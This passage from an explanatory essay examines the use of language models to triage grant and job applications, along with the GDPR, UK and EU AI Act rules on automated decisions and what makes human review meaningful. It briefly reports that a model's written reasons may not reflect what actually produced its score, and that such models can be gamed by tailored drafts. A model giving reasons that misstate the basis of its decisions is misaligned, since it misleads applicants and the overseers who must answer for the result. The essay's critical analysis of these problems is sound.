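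These arguments apply less to a small call such as CRANE's. If it had received 100 proposals and a reviewer needed half an hour for each, reading them all once would have taken 50 hours, or two and a half hours for each of 20 reviewers.

Without a model, applications to larger calls may still not get a careful reading by an expert. UKRI also plans to test initial triage by its own staff and to make more use of demand management, such as limits on how many applications a university may submit. Salmon cites a warning, from a review of peer review, that such limits shift the work of selection to universities, some of which are less experienced at it. A funder could also draw lots. This would lose more of the best proposals than even a weak model's ranking would, but it wouldn't repeatedly reject the same kind of applicant, and applicants couldn't improve their chances by tailoring what they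 write.

### What rejected applicants lose

Mari Moora, the University of Tartu's vice rector for research, objects to the Estonian Research Council's plan to test AI on funding applications. She argues in ERR News' *Prorector* that a human expert is personally responsible for an assessment, has to declare conflicts of interest and risks their reputation by acting improperly. Nobody is accountable in this way for an AI-generated assessment, she says, and it is hard to know which considerations led to it.

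Moora fears that this makes decisions harder to challenge. Someone who appeals against a funding decision normally has to show an error of judgement or procedure. If a reviewer wrote that the sample was too small, the applicant can point to the page that justifies its size, but a score without reasons contains no specific criticism to rebut.

A language model can write reasons for each rejection, which would help applicants correct factual mistakes. But those reasons may not be what produced the score. If a model scores a text higher because it resembles the model's own writing, its written reasons may still be about the strength of the argument. Human reviewers also hide or misunderstand their own reasons, so this difference is one of degree. Responsibility differs more, because an organisation can question a reviewer, stop using them or hold them to a rule about conflicts of interest. When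 it uses a model, the organisation itself has to answer for the result, and it should name a person to do so.

Moora also expects researchers to start writing for the algorithm instead of presenting their ideas so that an expert can best judge them. The experiments on small models in which repeating a search query raised a passage's relevance label suggest that this could work. Applicants learn human reviewers' preferences too, but there are many reviewers and their preferences differ. A single model with a fixed prompt is much easier to write for, especially since applicants can test drafts on the same model.

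She also worries that a model might undervalue unconventional ideas, and that using one could breach the confidentiality of unpublished work in proposals. Funders can protect proposals, as UKRI did in the Gemma study by allowing the models to run only on a secure system cut off from the internet. That restriction also kept the researchers from testing the leading commercial models.

Kristiina Tõnnisson, who heads the research council, replied in ERR's *Prorektor* that no decisions had been made. Moora doesn't oppose testing as such, but she wants the council to decide first what the AI would do and how to judge the results. CRANE's call document also left these questions open.

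### The law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble mentions online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

Exceptions apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An employer that gets too many applications may argue that automatic rejection is necessary for entering into contracts, but this is harder to defend if the employer could afford to have people read the applications. Consent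 is also doubtful when people can't apply without giving it.

The word "solely" doesn't necessarily exempt companies that split the work, with one calculating a score and another making the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had calculated the probability that a woman would repay a loan, and a lender that received the figure refused her. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score, even though the lender couldn't.

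The case concerned credit, but its reasoning should also apply to a vendor that scores job applicants. If employers almost always reject people with a low score, the vendor may be making the decision for the purposes of Article 22, even if a recruiter sends the rejection. How strongly an employer relies on the score is a question of fact, and records of how often its recruiters overrode the recommendation would help to answer it.

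In February 2025, the same court ruled in a case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet that people can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. An employer could work this out for a language model by editing the file and scoring it again. For example, the employer could tell the graduate with the 200-word application that a concrete example of her work with Excel would have raised her score from 2 to 3. An explanation based on these tests is more trustworthy than the reasons the model gives when asked, provided that the employer repeats the runs often enough to rule out noise.

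Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but relaxed this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions automatically if they have a lawful basis for using the data. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or trade union membership. CVs often contain such details, so an employer that screens them automatically may fall under the stricter limits without intending to.

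The EU rule prohibits an automatic rejection of the graduate unless an exception applies. The British rule usually allows it, but requires the employer to tell her and offer her a way to challenge it.

It is less clear whether either rule protects an applicant for a small research grant. Being refused £10,000 for a pilot project may not be "significant" in the legal sense. But CRANE allowed early-career researchers to request their own salaries, and for someone whose contract depends on the grant, a rejection can matter as much as losing a job.

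The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it filters job applications, evaluates candidates or marks students' work, but its list doesn't include research grants. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell applicants that they are using such a system. The EU has postponed these duties for recruitment systems to December 2027.

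The AI Act doesn't require a person to decide each case. An employer could satisfy the Act's oversight rules with someone who monitors the system and can intervene, and still break Article 22 of the GDPR because nobody took part in the individual decisions.

California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone protects people who already have a job, but by itself it does not protect applicants whom a model screens out.

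### When human involvement is meaningful

Both the European and the British rules depend on whether a person really took part in the decision. The British act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

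Suppose a model recommends rejecting 200 applicants, and a recruiter who sees only their names and scores approves the list within an hour. That leaves at most 18 seconds per person. The recruiter has no evidence except the score, and so no sound basis for overruling the model. Even if the recruiter opens each file, the process still pushes strongly towards approval if disagreeing with the model requires a written justification and agreeing takes one click.

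The stage at which people review applications also matters. CRANE's panel was to make the final ranking, and its members could have judged every remaining proposal carefully without being involved in any of the tool's rejections. An organisation that promises to keep people in charge of "final decisions" should therefore include first-stage rejections among them, because they end the application.

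When rejected applicants can appeal, a person reviews only the contested decisions, which costs much less than reading every file. But appeals help only applicants who suspect a mistake and are willing to complain. If an employer wrongly rejects 16 people and one in ten of them appeals, it will hear from one or two. Auditing a random sample of rejected files can help estimate how many others were wrongly rejected, though it may not identify every one.

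How often people overrule the model is a useful sign of whether they are checking its decisions, although it can be hard to interpret. The reviewers at "la Caixa" overruled the model on 38% of the flagged proposals, so their check wasn't a formality. A rate near zero might mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is reading the cases. A high rate doesn't prove that the reviewers have good judgement, since in the Ghanaian teacher recruitment human overrides removed most of the gain from GPT-4's grades.

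An employer can find out which explanation is right by secretly adding good applications, with low scores attached, to the proposed rejections. Suppose it adds 20, and recruiters who read files without a score recognise 70% of good applicants. A recruiter who still reads the files properly should overturn about 14 of these rejections, and would overturn eight or fewer only about once in 200 such tests. A recruiter who overturns only four is mostly following the score, even if they sign every rejection.
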